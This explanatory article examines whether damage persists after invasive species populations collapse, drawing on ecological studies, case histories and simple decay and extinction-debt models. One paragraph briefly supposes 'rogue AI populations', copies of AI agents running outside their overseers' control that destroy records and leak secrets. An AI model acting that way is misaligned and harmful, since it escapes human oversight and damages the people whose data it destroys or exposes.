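# Lasting damage after an invasive population collapses

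## Invasions that rise and collapse, and why recovery is often assumed

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species outside its natural range, deliberately or as a stowaway in a shipment, and it establishes itself and spreads. The species is called invasive, or an invader, if it also causes harm in the new region. One example is the zebra mussel, a small shellfish that now covers the beds of many North American lakes and rivers. A native insect that multiplies in a warm summer is not an invader under this definition, and neither is an imported plant that never spreads beyond the garden.

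Harmful species are a minority of those that people have moved. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, part of an intergovernmental biodiversity assessment, put the number of established alien species worldwide at more than 37,000. They report evidence of harm for more than 3,500 and classify only these as invasive. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, argue that "invasive" should mainly describe a species' capacity to spread, partly because the effects of many introduced species have never been assessed, and partly because pollution or habitat loss can make it hard to tell what the introduced species did. Harm also depends on who is judging. Two species of spinefoot, a plant-eating fish, have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock, but they also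 rank first in both volume and value in the fisheries of Cyprus. A definition that includes harm is still the useful one for asking whether harm lasts. Most of the evidence on that question concerns ecological harm, meaning damage to native species and their habitats.

### The course of a boom and bust

Some invasive populations rise rapidly to very high numbers and then undergo a large, lasting fall, a pattern ecologists call a boom and bust. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) divides a single boom and bust into four phases.

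Before the boom, the species is absent or so scarce that few people notice it. This phase can be long. Biologists first found *Marenzelleria*, a group of burrowing worms, in the Baltic Sea in 1985, but the worms became markedly more numerous across most of the sea only in the mid-2000s, according to *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability*. The population grows quickly during the boom and falls quickly during the bust. Afterward, it persists well below its peak or disappears. Lasting damage would show in this last phase, which has no fixed end.

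An invasive population can collapse when predators, parasites or diseases begin to attack it, when a later invader displaces it, when it exhausts its food or spoils its own habitat, when inbreeding weakens it, when people suppress it, or when the climate or surrounding vegetation changes for unrelated reasons. Researchers often do not know which of these happened. Of the 56 papers on booms and busts of non-native populations that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, 16 demonstrated a cause and 35 only proposed one. The cause affects whether the invader is likely to rebound, since new enemies may suppress it permanently, while a temporary change in the vegetation may reduce it only for a time.

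Ecologists also disagree about how often busts occur. Mark Williamson, in an influential 1996 book, thought them uncommon, and Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons concluded in 2004 that spontaneous crashes were a minor phenomenon. Mark Davis (2009) called decline after a period of dominance a common dynamic. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bust. Simberloff and Gibbons counted only declines of at least 90% in less than 30 years, while about a third of the quantitative studies in the 2017 review reported declines of 50% to 74%.

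Some of the apparent collapse comes from the way researchers measure it. They usually subtract a later low count from the highest count on record. The highest and lowest counts are both partly due to chance, so this method exaggerates the fall. Strayer and colleagues tested it on simulated populations that grew to a plateau and stayed there. When they added random variation to the counts, the method frequently found a collapse where there was none. Short records add to the problem, because a single rise and fall could be either a lasting collapse or the first swing of a population that will rise again. Of the 54 studies that gave a duration, 22 had records covering ten years or less.

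Newer work has not settled how often invasive populations collapse. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, followed 47 waterbird species for 40 years as they returned to restored habitat across 53 Spanish wetlands, and found booms and busts in over 75% of the cases they analysed. But the birds were native to the region, and the study's broadest definition of a boom and bust included any series with a single peak between lower periods. The result is better evidence that colonising populations in general tend to overshoot than of how many harmful invaders will collapse.

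### From fewer invaders to less harm

Even when an invader really has collapsed, the harm may continue. People often assume that the ecosystem is returning to its earlier state because the invader that caused the damage has declined.

The assumption that nature recovers from invasions is old. Almost a century ago Charles Elton, a founder of the study of invasions, wrote of introduced species entering a country "in which it does not at first fit harmoniously". The words "at first" allow for harmony later. Strayer and colleagues link the popularity of the boom-and-bust story to a belief in a balance of nature that restores itself after a disturbance. They cite a survey in the Netherlands in which an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

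Strayer and colleagues find similar claims in books for general readers, naming Emma Marris's *Rambunctious Garden*, Ken Thompson's *Where Do Camels Belong?* and Fred Pearce's *The New Wild*. Pearce writes that introduced species mostly die out quickly or "settle down and become model eco-citizens". Strayer and colleagues also cite Thompson, Pearce and a 2011 article in *The Economist* for the advice that seems to follow from such claims, to leave the invader alone and let its numbers fall.

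That advice assumes that a troublesome invader will probably decline without help, and that the damage will mend once it has. The second assumption could be false even if the first were true in every case. Much of the scientific argument has been about the first, which Strayer and colleagues reject as a basis for policy, calling it "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that problem species will soon go away. They add that a bust that people caused, by poisoning, trapping or releasing a natural enemy, is no evidence that the species would have gone away by itself.

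The second claim has some merit. Much of the harm that invaders do is continuing pressure, such as crayfish eating snails, and it stops when the invaders die. But whether the snails recover depends on whether any survived nearby, whether they still have somewhere to live, and what other species have moved in. Ecologists call changes that persist after the pressure stops legacy effects.

Managers face this question at two points. During the boom, they must decide whether to spend money on control. If all the damage will heal, waiting does only temporary harm, which may be preferable to paying for a campaign that might fail. If some of the damage is permanent, waiting means accepting it, and there may be more of it the larger the population grows and the longer it stays large. After the bust, they must decide whether to pay for restoration, such as replanting, or trust the ecosystem to recover.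 Roy and colleagues estimate that biological invasions cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, of which management accounted for only 8%. They also report that 45% of countries invest nothing in managing invaders, so much waiting already happens, whatever the reasons.

### Population size and impact

Inferring recovery from a population's decline confuses the number of invaders with their impact, the change they cause. Haubrock and colleagues define impact broadly, as any measurable effect on biodiversity, ecosystems, economies or society, good or bad. Population size and impact often rise together early in an invasion, which is probably why people expect them to fall together.

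In the Hudson River in New York, the impact of invasive zebra mussels on zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that many young fish eat, fell even though the number of mussels did not. The mussels reduce zooplankton by filtering the water to feed. During the first 20 years of the invasion, the mussels' death rate rose from 46% a year to more than 99%, partly because native blue crabs had begun to eat more of them, but enough young mussels settled each year to replace the dead. Strayer and colleagues compared mussel numbers with zooplankton for 1993 to 2013 and found essentially no correlation, with the number of mussels accounting for less than 1% of the variation in zooplankton. The impact apparently fell because the mussels' body size shifted.

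This example is encouraging because the harm shrank while the invader stayed, but it also shows that harm can't simply be inferred from population size. Harm can also persist after numbers fall, because the two may not be proportional. If crayfish in a lake destroyed all the underwater plants once they reached a quarter of their peak numbers, a 70% crash would greatly reduce trap catches but do nothing for the plants, because the remaining 30% would still be enough to suppress them. In this case the surviving crayfish explain the damage, and removing more of them might help. Strayer and colleagues also mention impacts that arrive late, impacts that need a larger push to reverse than they needed to occur, and impacts that cannot be reversed. In those cases the population count, even if it is zero, is a poor guide to the state of the ecosystem.

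### What recovery is measured against

To find out whether an ecosystem has recovered, ecologists have to measure the ecosystem as well as the invader. People introduced the rusty crayfish to lakes in northern Wisconsin in the 1960s, partly by emptying bait buckets, and it devastated underwater plants and the animals that live among them. Since 1975, researchers have recorded crayfish declines in about half of the lakes they surveyed, without human intervention. In *Long-term macrophyte and snail community responses to population declines*, Szydlowski, Elgin and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to the plants and snails afterwards in ten of these lakes.

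Plants and snails are part of each lake's native community, the native species that live in the same place and affect one another by eating, sheltering or competing with each other. A community can be described by its species richness, which is the number of species in it, and by abundance, which is how much there is of a species or group. Abundance is usually measured by counting individuals or, for plants, by the amount of ground they cover. In the Wisconsin lakes, divers swam along 25-metre lines and noted which plants crossed a short band at every metre. These records gave them both an index of abundance and a minimum figure for richness. Across all ten lakes they recorded more than 40 plant species and 25 snail species.

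Assessing recovery requires measuring both abundance and species richness, because either can recover without the other. Plants on a lake bed may be as abundant as before but include only two or three of the species that used to grow there. Richness doesn't show how abundant each species is, since it counts a species with a single stem the same as one that fills a bay. Neither measure shows whether the species present are the original ones, so a list of species is also useful.

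The obvious way to judge recovery is to compare a lake with its condition before the invasion, but often nobody measured that. In some of the Wisconsin lakes, the crayfish were already past their peak when the records began. An old baseline can also mislead, because lakes change for reasons unrelated to crayfish. In two of the ten lakes, water clarity changed considerably during the study. Ecologists therefore use a reference site, a comparable place that was never invaded, or only lightly, and had the same weather over the same years. Szydlowski and colleagues used lakes where crayfish had stayed scarce throughout. They also tracked lakes where crayfish had stayed numerous, to see what happens without a decline. If the plants in a lake that has lost its crayfish come to resemble those in the low-crayfish lakes, that is evidence of recovery, but if they still resemble those in the high-crayfish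 lakes, the collapse has made little difference.

The comparison depends on how similar the lakes were before the invasion. A reference lake may have had fewer crayfish because it already had a softer bottom or more fish, and some of the apparent lasting damage may be due to that earlier difference. Repeated surveys help because they show whether the gap is closing. Surveys of these lakes from 1987 to 2020 found partial recovery, so neither full recovery nor permanent damage is a safe assumption.

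A similar question applies to rogue AI populations, which are large numbers of running copies of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) acting outside the control of the people responsible for them. Whether or not one has ever existed, such a population could in principle grow, peak and die out. Its collapse would not restore the records it had destroyed or make the secrets it had published secret again.

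## What counts as a legacy effect

A legacy effect is a change that an invader caused and that persists after the invader has gone or become rare. If the remaining invaders explain the change, it is not a legacy effect. Some ecologists define the term more strictly than others. *Gone but Not Forgotten?* (Corbin and D'Antonio 2012), a review of invasive plants, applies it to effects that persist after a plant's removal and influence the community or the ecosystem "over some ensuing period". *Legacy Effects* (Cuddington 2011) uses a stricter definition, under which the change must last a long time after the species has died out locally or ceased its activity, and must affect other species. Cuddington's example is farming, which can alter soil structure and vegetation for centuries.

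These definitions work well for a species that has disappeared or stopped what it was doing. After a bust, some invaders often survive and remain active, so the definition used here also needs the condition about remaining numbers. It sets no minimum duration, so a change that fades within two years still counts as a legacy effect.

Corbin and D'Antonio expect legacies especially where an invader has wiped out resident species locally, where it has changed the stock of a resource such as a soil nutrient, or where its effects combine with other environmental changes, such as acid rain or a warming climate. A plant that has vanished from a valley cannot regrow there until seed arrives from elsewhere, and nutrients that built up over decades may take decades to decline. Legacies are harder to identify when other environmental changes contribute, because the invader is then only part of the cause.

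### Damage that resembles a legacy

Surviving invaders can continue to cause damage, as when crayfish still suppress a lake's plants after the crayfish population has fallen by 70%. One check is to compare the ecosystem at the same low density of invaders before and after the boom. If a lake had plenty of plants when crayfish were first scarce, but has almost none now that they are equally scarce, the present crayfish can't be the whole explanation. A more direct check is to remove the survivors from part of the lake and see whether the plants return.

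Removing an invader can also do harm. Pulling up weeds disturbs the soil and lets in light, and felling invasive trees removes most of the living material on a site. If the ground is bare a year later, either the invader or the clearing may have caused it. Researchers can separate the two effects by doing similar work on ground that the invader never reached.

The surroundings may have changed for unrelated reasons, such as a drought or a new source of pollution. In that case, a reference site should show the same change. The invader may also never have caused the damage. Tekiela and Barney (2017), in *Invasion Shadows*, note that an ecosystem may fail to recover after a removal because something else had degraded it, although they think the evidence increasingly points to the invaders. If a weed spread because overgrazing had already killed the native plants, their absence would not be a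 legacy effect of the weed, however long it lasted.

### Peacock bass in Lake Gatun

The fish of Lake Gatun, the reservoir that forms the main channel of the Panama Canal, are a difficult case. In the 1960s people brought peacock bass, a predatory fish from the Amazon, to Panama for sport fishing. Some escaped, and by the early 1970s the bass had colonised the lake. *100-year time series reveal little morphological change following impoundment and predator invasion* recounts a 1973 report by the ecologists Thomas Zaret and Robert Paine that the bass had almost immediately eliminated six of the eight formerly common native species.

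Sharpe, De León and colleagues (2017), in *Tropical fish community does not recover 45 years after predator introduction*, repeated the historical sampling at two sites. Native fish in the shallows were 96% less abundant than before the bass arrived, and species richness, adjusted for the number of fish caught, had fallen by 64%. In one arm of the lake, the team recaptured only three of the 12 native species that Zaret and Paine had recorded there in 1972, according to the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Predator invasion had devastating, long-term effects on native fish*.

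The bass never left, so this may not be a legacy effect, even though it has lasted almost half a century. Sharpe and colleagues found that bass were still the most abundant predator in the lake. Their density is fairly low, but it was also low when they did the original damage. Flood, Loftus and Trexler (2024), in *Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?*, note that the collapse Zaret and Paine recorded occurred at densities below 0.05 bass per square metre.

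The simplest explanation is that the bass are still eating the native fish. The comparison with Lake Bayano, which has no peacock bass, fits this. The small species that bass commonly eat were 307 times as abundant in Bayano as in Gatun, but the total diversity of native fish did not differ significantly between the lakes, which suggests that few species had disappeared completely from Gatun. If most species survive there in small numbers and still haven't multiplied after 45 years, something is probably keeping their numbers low. Lake Gatun is therefore good evidence that an invader can do lasting harm at low density, but weak evidence of a legacy effect.

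The continuing harm may not be entirely due to the bass. The Smithsonian release lists other introduced fish that have increased, including the jaguar cichlid, which reached both Gatun and the other bass lake in the comparison sometime between 2004 and 2013.

Gatun Lake changed again after engineers enlarged the Panama Canal in 2016, which let more sea fish in through the locks. Neumann reports in *Not only ships, but also many fish use the Panama Canal* that sea fish rose from 26% of the total weight of fish before the expansion to 76% in 2019–2023. Introduced freshwater fish, mainly peacock bass and Nile tilapia, fell from 57% to 13%, and native freshwater fish from 17% to 11%. A smaller share of the total doesn't prove that there are fewer bass, but the introduced freshwater fish went from more than three times the weight of the natives to only slightly more. This might have been a chance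 to see whether the natives recover as the bass decline, but if they don't, large predators from the sea, such as tarpon, could also be the reason. A better test would be to clear the bass and other introduced predators from a netted-off bay that small native fish could still enter.

### A simple model of damage and decay

Numbers help to show how far damage can lag behind a population. The simplest model treats damage as a stock, which invaders add to and natural processes wear away:

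dE/dt = aN − dE

E is the amount of environmental change, N is the number of invaders, a is the change each invader adds per year, and d is the decay rate, the proportion of existing change that wears away per year. The term dE/dt is the rate at which E changes, and the d's in it are calculus notation, not the decay rate. If N stays constant, E rises until decay offsets the new change, then levels off at aN/d. *Ecosystem engineering, environmental decay and environmental states of landscapes* presents a fuller model based on the same balance between how fast organisms alter a landscape and how fast the alterations decay.

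Suppose that d is 0.07, so about 7% of the change wears away each year. Its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half once nothing adds to it, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.07, or about 10 years. Suppose also that the invader has been there long enough for E to level off, and that its numbers then fall suddenly by 95%. The surviving 5% can sustain 5% of the original damage indefinitely. The other 95% decays, and after ten years the total, as a fraction of the peak, is

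0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−0.07 × 10) ≈ 0.52

A manager would find the invaders at 5% of their peak population but the damage at 52% of its peak. The survivors account for 5 of those 52 percentage points, and the other 47 are the legacy effect.

The result depends heavily on d. This table gives the damage that remains, as a share of its peak, after the same 95% fall:

| Decay rate per year | Half-life | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
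|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 year | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 10 years | 72% | 52% | 17% |
| 0.007 | 99 years | 97% | 94% | 82% |

Counting invaders would be a reasonable way to judge recovery in the top row, where the damage follows the population closely, but it would be almost useless for a generation in the bottom row.

The length of the boom also matters, because a short boom does much less harm than a long one of the same height, provided that the damage decays at all. If an invader quickly reaches its peak and stays there for five years, the damage builds up to 1 − e^(−0.07 × 5), or about 30% of the level it would eventually reach. If the population then falls by 95%, the damage ten years later is only about 17% of that eventual level, compared with 52% after a long invasion.

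If d is zero, E never declines, so a five-year boom leaves permanent damage, and each year of invasion adds to E without limit. Small populations also matter more in this case, because a population at 5% of its peak would do as much permanent damage in a century as the peak population did in five years.

Structures and other changes that organisms leave behind decay at very different rates. *The ghosts of ecosystem engineers* (Albertson, Sklar and colleagues, 2022) compiles examples. The pits that stingrays dig while feeding last about four days. A woodpecker occupies its tree hole for about a month, but the hole lasts about 50 years. Termite mounds can last 4,000 years. Most of these animals are not invaders, but the same physical processes wear away what invaders build. A single invader can also cause several changes that decay at different rates, so an ecosystem may recover quickly in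 one respect and hardly at all in another.

### Slow recovery, hysteresis and irreversible loss

In the model, any damage with a decay rate above zero eventually heals if the invader disappears. Real ecosystems can also stay in a damaged state after the invader is gone, or lose something that cannot come back. All three outcomes look the same soon after a bust, when the invader is rare and the damage is still there.

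If recovery is merely slow, repeated surveys should show the gap between the damaged site and its reference site narrowing without help, for example by half every decade.

In hysteresis, an ecosystem recovers only after the pressure on it falls below the level that caused the collapse. A hypothetical lake might lose its plants when crayfish exceed ten per trap, but regain them only when crayfish fall below two. At five per trap, the lake could have plants or be bare, depending on whether crayfish were last above ten or below two. The sign of hysteresis is damage that stays the same for many years after the invader has fallen below the level that caused the collapse. The evidence would be stronger if trapping more crayfish or replanting brought back plants that persisted after the work stopped. A later section covers the mathematics.

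Irreversible loss is damage that no known intervention can undo, most clearly the extinction of a species. Surveys of the damaged site alone can't establish extinction, because the species may survive elsewhere. A native fish that has disappeared from Lake Gatun but still lives in Lake Bayano could in principle be reintroduced. Damage is also practically irreversible if recovery would take longer than a human lifetime or cost more than anyone could afford. At the lowest decay rate in the table, 90% recovery would take about 330 years even if every invader vanished.

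Telling these outcomes apart requires a long record. Flood and colleagues studied the African jewelfish, a small predatory fish that reached Everglades National Park in Florida in 2000, stayed scarce until 2012, then boomed and had collapsed by 2018. For the next four years, the native fish community still resembled the one present during the boom and differed from those of all earlier periods back to 1978. Jewelfish were also scarce from 2000 to 2011, but the native community did not look like this then, so the few jewelfish left after the collapse are unlikely to fully explain the difference.

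That comparison is the check for survivors' effects described above, and it supports calling the change a legacy, but it can't show which kind. Flood and colleagues suggest hysteresis as one possibility, along with frequent droughts that delay recovery, continuing harm from the few remaining jewelfish, and priority effects, in which species that establish first after a disturbance keep out later arrivals. Ordinary slow recovery would also fit. If the gap halved every ten years, only about 24% of it would have closed in four years, and variation between surveys could easily hide that.

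Whether a legacy effect is found also depends on the measure used. An earlier analysis of the same invasion, which Flood and colleagues discuss, found that several common native fishes had returned to the densities expected for the water conditions. Flood and colleagues examined the relative abundance of all the species and found that it had not recovered. Both results can be true, because a few species can recover while the balance among the rest stays altered.

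### How researchers measure legacies

Researchers who compare a site before and after an invasion, as in the Everglades, can mistake unrelated changes for effects of the invader. Flood and colleagues reduced this risk by accounting for how long ago each marsh had last dried out. The phase of the invasion accounted for 22% of the variation in the fish community, and time since drying for 14%. Without that adjustment, they might have attributed some of the effects of drought to jewelfish.

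Researchers without earlier records often compare invaded ground with uninvaded ground nearby. Like the Wisconsin reference lakes, the uninvaded ground may have been different before the invasion. To measure a legacy rather than the invader's present effect, researchers need to compare ground the invader used to occupy with ground it never reached.

Where an invader has spread everywhere, researchers can only clear some plots and compare them with plots still full of the invader. If the invader has left a strong legacy, the cleared plots will still resemble the invaded ones, and a researcher may conclude that the invader did little harm. In the decay model with d at 0.07, the difference between cleared and invaded plots after five years is only about 30% of the true impact. If the damage were permanent (d = 0), the plots would not differ at all.

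In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tekiela and Barney (2017) combined 174 studies of invasive plants to examine whether study design affects the results. Of these, 112 compared invaded with uninvaded ground and 62 compared invaded with cleared ground. On average, the first design showed no overall effect of invasion, while the second showed a significant negative one. Much of this contrast came from averaging increases and decreases together. If one plant raises soil carbon and another lowers it by the same amount, the average change is zero, although both plants changed the soil. When Tekiela and Barney considered only the size of the changes, both designs showed similarly large effects.

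Some differences between the two study designs remained. Along rivers, comparisons with uninvaded ground showed larger impacts than comparisons with cleared ground. For invasive trees the reverse was true, perhaps because felling trees is itself a large disturbance. Nine studies used both designs, which makes them more informative than comparisons between studies of different plants in different places. In six, comparison with cleared plots showed a smaller impact, and in the other three there was no difference. A legacy would produce this pattern, but so would differences between the invaded and uninvaded plots that predated the invasion.

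Tekiela and Barney also found that the difference between cleared and invaded plots tended to grow with the years since clearing, as expected if a legacy fades gradually. They conclude that legacy effects exist on average in such studies, but the evidence is thin. Time since clearing explained only about 7% of the variation, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 6% of the time. They acknowledge that the cleared plots might instead have been recovering from the clearing itself.

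The same difficulty affected Tekiela and Barney's field experiment in *Invasion Shadows*, which combined several designs. At three forest sites in Virginia, they studied Japanese stiltgrass, an invasive grass of the forest floor. They left some invaded and some uninvaded plots alone, pulled the grass out of other invaded plots, and sowed it in other uninvaded ones. They expected the cleared plots to gradually become more like the uninvaded ones. Instead, almost all the change happened in the first year, and over three years the plant community in the cleared plots became unlike that of either the invaded or the uninvaded plots. The cleared plots had two to three more species than the uninvaded ones, many of them weeds.

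Tekiela and Barney describe this as a legacy, but say they cannot tell whether the extra plants came in because of the weeding, the additional light and moisture, or the absence of competition from the grass. They pulled up stiltgrass every summer, so the disturbance continued throughout the experiment. The sown plots don't resolve the question, because stiltgrass covered only about 1% of the ground in them for the first two years and 20% in the third, while earlier work had suggested that many of its effects begin at about 40%. Pulling up a similar amount of native vegetation each summer in another set of uninvaded plots would have shown how much of the change came from the weeding.

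## Extinctions already incurred and extinctions still owed

Extinction has a decay rate of zero in the model above, so the number of species an invader has wiped out can't fall when the invader collapses. The number may keep rising, because some surviving species may have too few individuals or too little habitat to last.

### Kinds of extinction

A species is globally extinct when no individual is alive anywhere. Roy and colleagues give the example of two rice rat species, found only in the Galápagos, that the invasive black rat wiped out. In a local extinction, the species disappears from one place but survives elsewhere.

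A species is extinct in the wild when all the survivors are in zoos, botanic gardens or similar institutions. Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues (2026), in *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia*, put the number of such animal and plant species at 81. The ʻakikiki, a forest bird of the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi, is probably a recent addition. Nobody has seen the last known wild individual since August 2025, and Maui Now's *New research links avian malaria to loss of ʻakikiki in the wild* (2026) describes evidence that avian malaria, spread by introduced mosquitoes, caused the bird's loss from the wild.

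Functional extinction means that a few individuals remain, but too few to play the species' former part in the ecosystem, such as carrying seeds.

A species can also disappear through interbreeding. If native fish make up 20% of a mixed population and mate at random with a related invader, only 4% of the next generation will have two native parents, and only 0.16% of the generation after that will have purely native ancestry. Even if every pure invader then died, its genes would remain in the hybrids. The loss is irreversible unless an unmixed population survives elsewhere. *Losing cichlid fish biodiversity* describes an early stage of this process in African tilapia, which became more alike in their genes and body shape after introduced tilapia colonised their waters.

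Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, according to Roy and colleagues, and were the only known driver in 16%. In the 44% where they were one of several known drivers, hunting, habitat loss or another pressure also contributed, and some of those species might have died out anyway. Roy and colleagues also count 1,215 documented local extinctions caused by at least 218 invasive species.

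Islands account for 90% of the global extinctions in which invaders were a major cause. Many island species live nowhere else, so a local loss is a global one, and many evolved without the kinds of predators people later brought. Extinction records are incomplete, especially for small animals. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, notes that studies of snail shell collections suggest at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the official Red List includes.

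### The tree snails of the Society Islands

The Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, had 51 species of *Partula*, a genus of small tree snails. Almost every species lived on only one island. People released the rosy wolf snail, *Euglandina*, on Tahiti in 1974 to control the giant African snail, an introduced crop pest, and on Moorea in 1977. *Euglandina* hunts other snails by following their slime trails, even several metres up trees.

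Nobody monitored either release. Gerlach recounts that the predator had spread widely on Moorea by 1982. In 1986 surveyors could find *Partula* there only in one valley that the predator had not yet reached, and six months later they found none in that valley either. On the island of Huahine, tree snails were abundant in 1991 and almost gone by 1994.

The snails had withstood heavy losses before. The biologist Henry Crampton collected about 400,000 of them in the early 20th century, and researchers who returned to Moorea in the 1960s found no notable change that they could attribute to his collecting. But *Euglandina* spread everywhere and ate both adults and young, while *Partula* breed slowly, with 4 to 41 births a year depending on the species. Gerlach calculates that the predators on one invaded hectare of Raiatea could eat at least 45,450 tree snails a year. The highest density before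 the invasion was 36,667 per hectare, so the predators could have eaten even the densest population in less than a year.

At least 39 of the 51 species disappeared from the wild. Ten of those survived in captivity, partly because geneticists had kept research colonies since the 1960s. The rest, at least 29 species, are probably extinct.

*Euglandina* has since declined throughout the Society Islands and died out on some of them. Gerlach and colleagues say the reason is unknown. Running out of prey is an obvious possibility. A second introduced predator, the New Guinea flatworm, is now the main threat to tree snails there.

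The bust helped only the snail species that had survived. Since 2004, surveyors have found scattered populations in 35 valleys on Tahiti and 11 on Moorea. In Tahiti's Fautaua Valley, the few remaining snails vanished when the predators surged again between 2008 and 2021, but several populations have since reappeared elsewhere in the valley. Gerlach concludes that predation now seems too low to eliminate the remaining populations.

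The captive species are an intermediate case. In 1995 conservationists released three species into a fenced reserve on Moorea, but *Euglandina* repeatedly got in and the attempt failed. From 2015 they released snails onto unfenced trees. The main success is *Partula tohiveana*, whose captive population had shrunk to four individuals in 1988. In September 2024, Gerlach and colleagues found four adults and 13 young without the paint marks that identify released snails, so they had been born in the wild.

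Seventeen snails are not a secure population, and Gerlach and colleagues call the result only a first step towards recovery. But it shows that a return can still be possible after about 20 generations in captivity. Releases continue, and *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (Bassi, 2026) reports on a recent shipment.

The forest may also have suffered from the loss of the snails, which ate decaying plant matter and the fungi and algae on leaves. Gerlach says that no other species has filled this role and that the forest's health has deteriorated since. The link is plausible, but nobody studied the snails' effect on the forest while they were abundant, so it is hard to tell how much of the deterioration their loss caused.

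### Guam's birds and the trees that relied on them

The effects of losing a species are better documented on Guam, an island in the western Pacific. The brown tree snake arrived there in the 1940s, probably on a cargo ship. Rogers, Buhle and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* that ten of the 12 native forest birds disappeared and the other two became functionally extinct. Pollock, Kastner and colleagues count nine losses out of 11 in *Recent recovery and expansion of Guam's locally endangered Såli (Micronesian Starling)*.

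The Guam flycatcher is globally extinct. The Guam kingfisher survived only in captivity for nearly 40 years, until conservationists released young birds on Palmyra Atoll, south of Hawaii. They are now breeding there, according to The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll*. Some of the other birds lost from Guam still live on neighbouring islands.

The snake population has since declined but not collapsed. Pollock and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 100 or more snakes per hectare at the peak and 25 to 50 by the late 1990s. Rodda, Fritts and Conry (1992), in *Origin and Population Growth of the Brown Tree Snake*, recorded a steeper decline at one site, to about 30% of its 1985 density by 1988, but warned that the decline might not last. In central Guam, which the snakes had overrun decades earlier, their numbers were still fluctuating and sometimes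 exceeded 50 per hectare.

With that many snakes left, the continued absence of most birds is only partly a legacy effect. The Micronesian starling has begun to recover where people control the snakes. Its numbers on Guam fell from about 17,000 in 1981 to between 60 and 120 in the early 1990s. Pollock and colleagues estimated the population at about 1,400 in 2018, and attribute the increase to snake control around an air base and to the starling's ability to nest and roost in built-up areas. Snakes still kill many of the fledglings that enter the forest.

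The loss of the birds has also affected the trees. About 70% of Guam's tree species have fleshy fruits suited to dispersal by birds. Rogers and colleagues studied two of them, *Psychotria mariana* and *Premna serratifolia*, on Guam and on three nearby islands that still have birds. They caught falling seeds in traps, planted seeds in a nursery to see how many germinated, and planted seedlings near and far from adult trees of the same species.

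| | *Psychotria*, Guam | *Psychotria*, islands with birds | *Premna*, Guam | *Premna*, islands with birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance a seed travels | 0.7 m | 5.4 m | 1.2 m | 8.2 m |
| Seeds that land under the parent tree | 94% | 26% | 96% | 40% |

Seeds that had probably passed through a bird were two to four times as likely to germinate as seeds in whole fruits, and seedlings survived better away from adult trees. Rogers and colleagues combined these effects in a model and estimated that the loss of birds had reduced the number of new seedlings by 61–72% for *Psychotria* and 87–92% for *Premna*.

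These figures are estimates from a model of two species. A shortage of seedlings doesn't necessarily lead to extinction, because a tree that produces thousands of seeds in its lifetime needs only one to replace it. Seedlings of both species are rare on Guam, as the model predicts, but Guam also has the most introduced grazing animals of the four islands, which could produce the same pattern, so the team measured the effect of the birds separately.

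If too few seedlings survive to replace the old trees, the forest could look healthy for decades while some of its species were heading for extinction. Removing every snake would not fix this unless the birds also returned. Caves, Jennings and colleagues (2013) found in *Natural Experiment Demonstrates That Bird Loss Leads to Cessation of Dispersal* that native seeds no longer reach Guam's degraded forest from intact forest nearby, so damaged areas are also less likely to recover.

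### Lake Victoria's cichlids

In Lake Victoria in East Africa, some native fish became abundant again, but many species did not return. The lake had about 500 cichlid species found nowhere else, all of which had evolved within the past 15,000 years. People secretly introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish, in 1954, and officials added more in 1962 and 1963. The perch stayed scarce for about two decades, then replaced most native species in Ugandan catches between 1982 and 1985. The same happened in Tanzania soon afterwards, according to *Was Lates Late?*.

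*Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania* reports that an hour's trawling in Lake Victoria's Mwanza Gulf brought up an average of 1,140 kilograms of cichlids before the Nile perch boom. During the 1980s, cichlids almost vanished from the gulf's deeper waters. About 200 species died out across the lake.

Early accounts mainly blamed the perch. *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* describes how later researchers came to suspect a combination of predation, fishing and eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water with nutrients from sources such as farm runoff and sewage. This matters for recovery because a decline in the perch would not clear the water.

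Some cichlids recovered. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* used the DNA of surviving fish to reconstruct past population sizes. Four species began to crash in the 1970s or 1980s and rebounded in the 1990s and 2000s, which matches the historical records.

A population crash removes genetic variation, and new mutations replace it only slowly, so a species can regain its numbers long before its genetic diversity. Van Rijssel and Witte (2013), in *Adaptive responses in resurgent Lake Victoria cichlids over the past 30 years*, found that the body shape of recovering species had also changed within a few decades.

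### Extinction debt

The species that an invader has already wiped out may be only part of the eventual loss. An extinction debt is the set of surviving species that will die out because of past changes unless conditions improve. Invasion debt is a separate concept that refers to future invasions and their harm.

Tilman, May and colleagues introduced the term in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994). In their model, species compete for patches of habitat, and the strongest competitor displaces all the others but is slow to colonise new patches. For that species, the model reduces to

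dp/dt = bp(1 − D − p) − mp

The share of all patches that the species occupies, p, settles at 1 − D − m/b, or at zero if that figure is negative. Here D is the share of all patches that people have destroyed, m is the rate at which the species dies out in occupied patches, and b is its colonisation rate.

Suppose that b is 0.1 a year and m is 0.08. The species originally occupies 1 − 0.8, or 20%, of the patches. If people destroy a random 20% of the patches, it still holds 16% of the original total the next day and may look secure. But its equilibrium is now zero, because it no longer colonises patches fast enough to replace the ones where it dies out. The decline is so slow that after a century it would still occupy about 6% of the original total.

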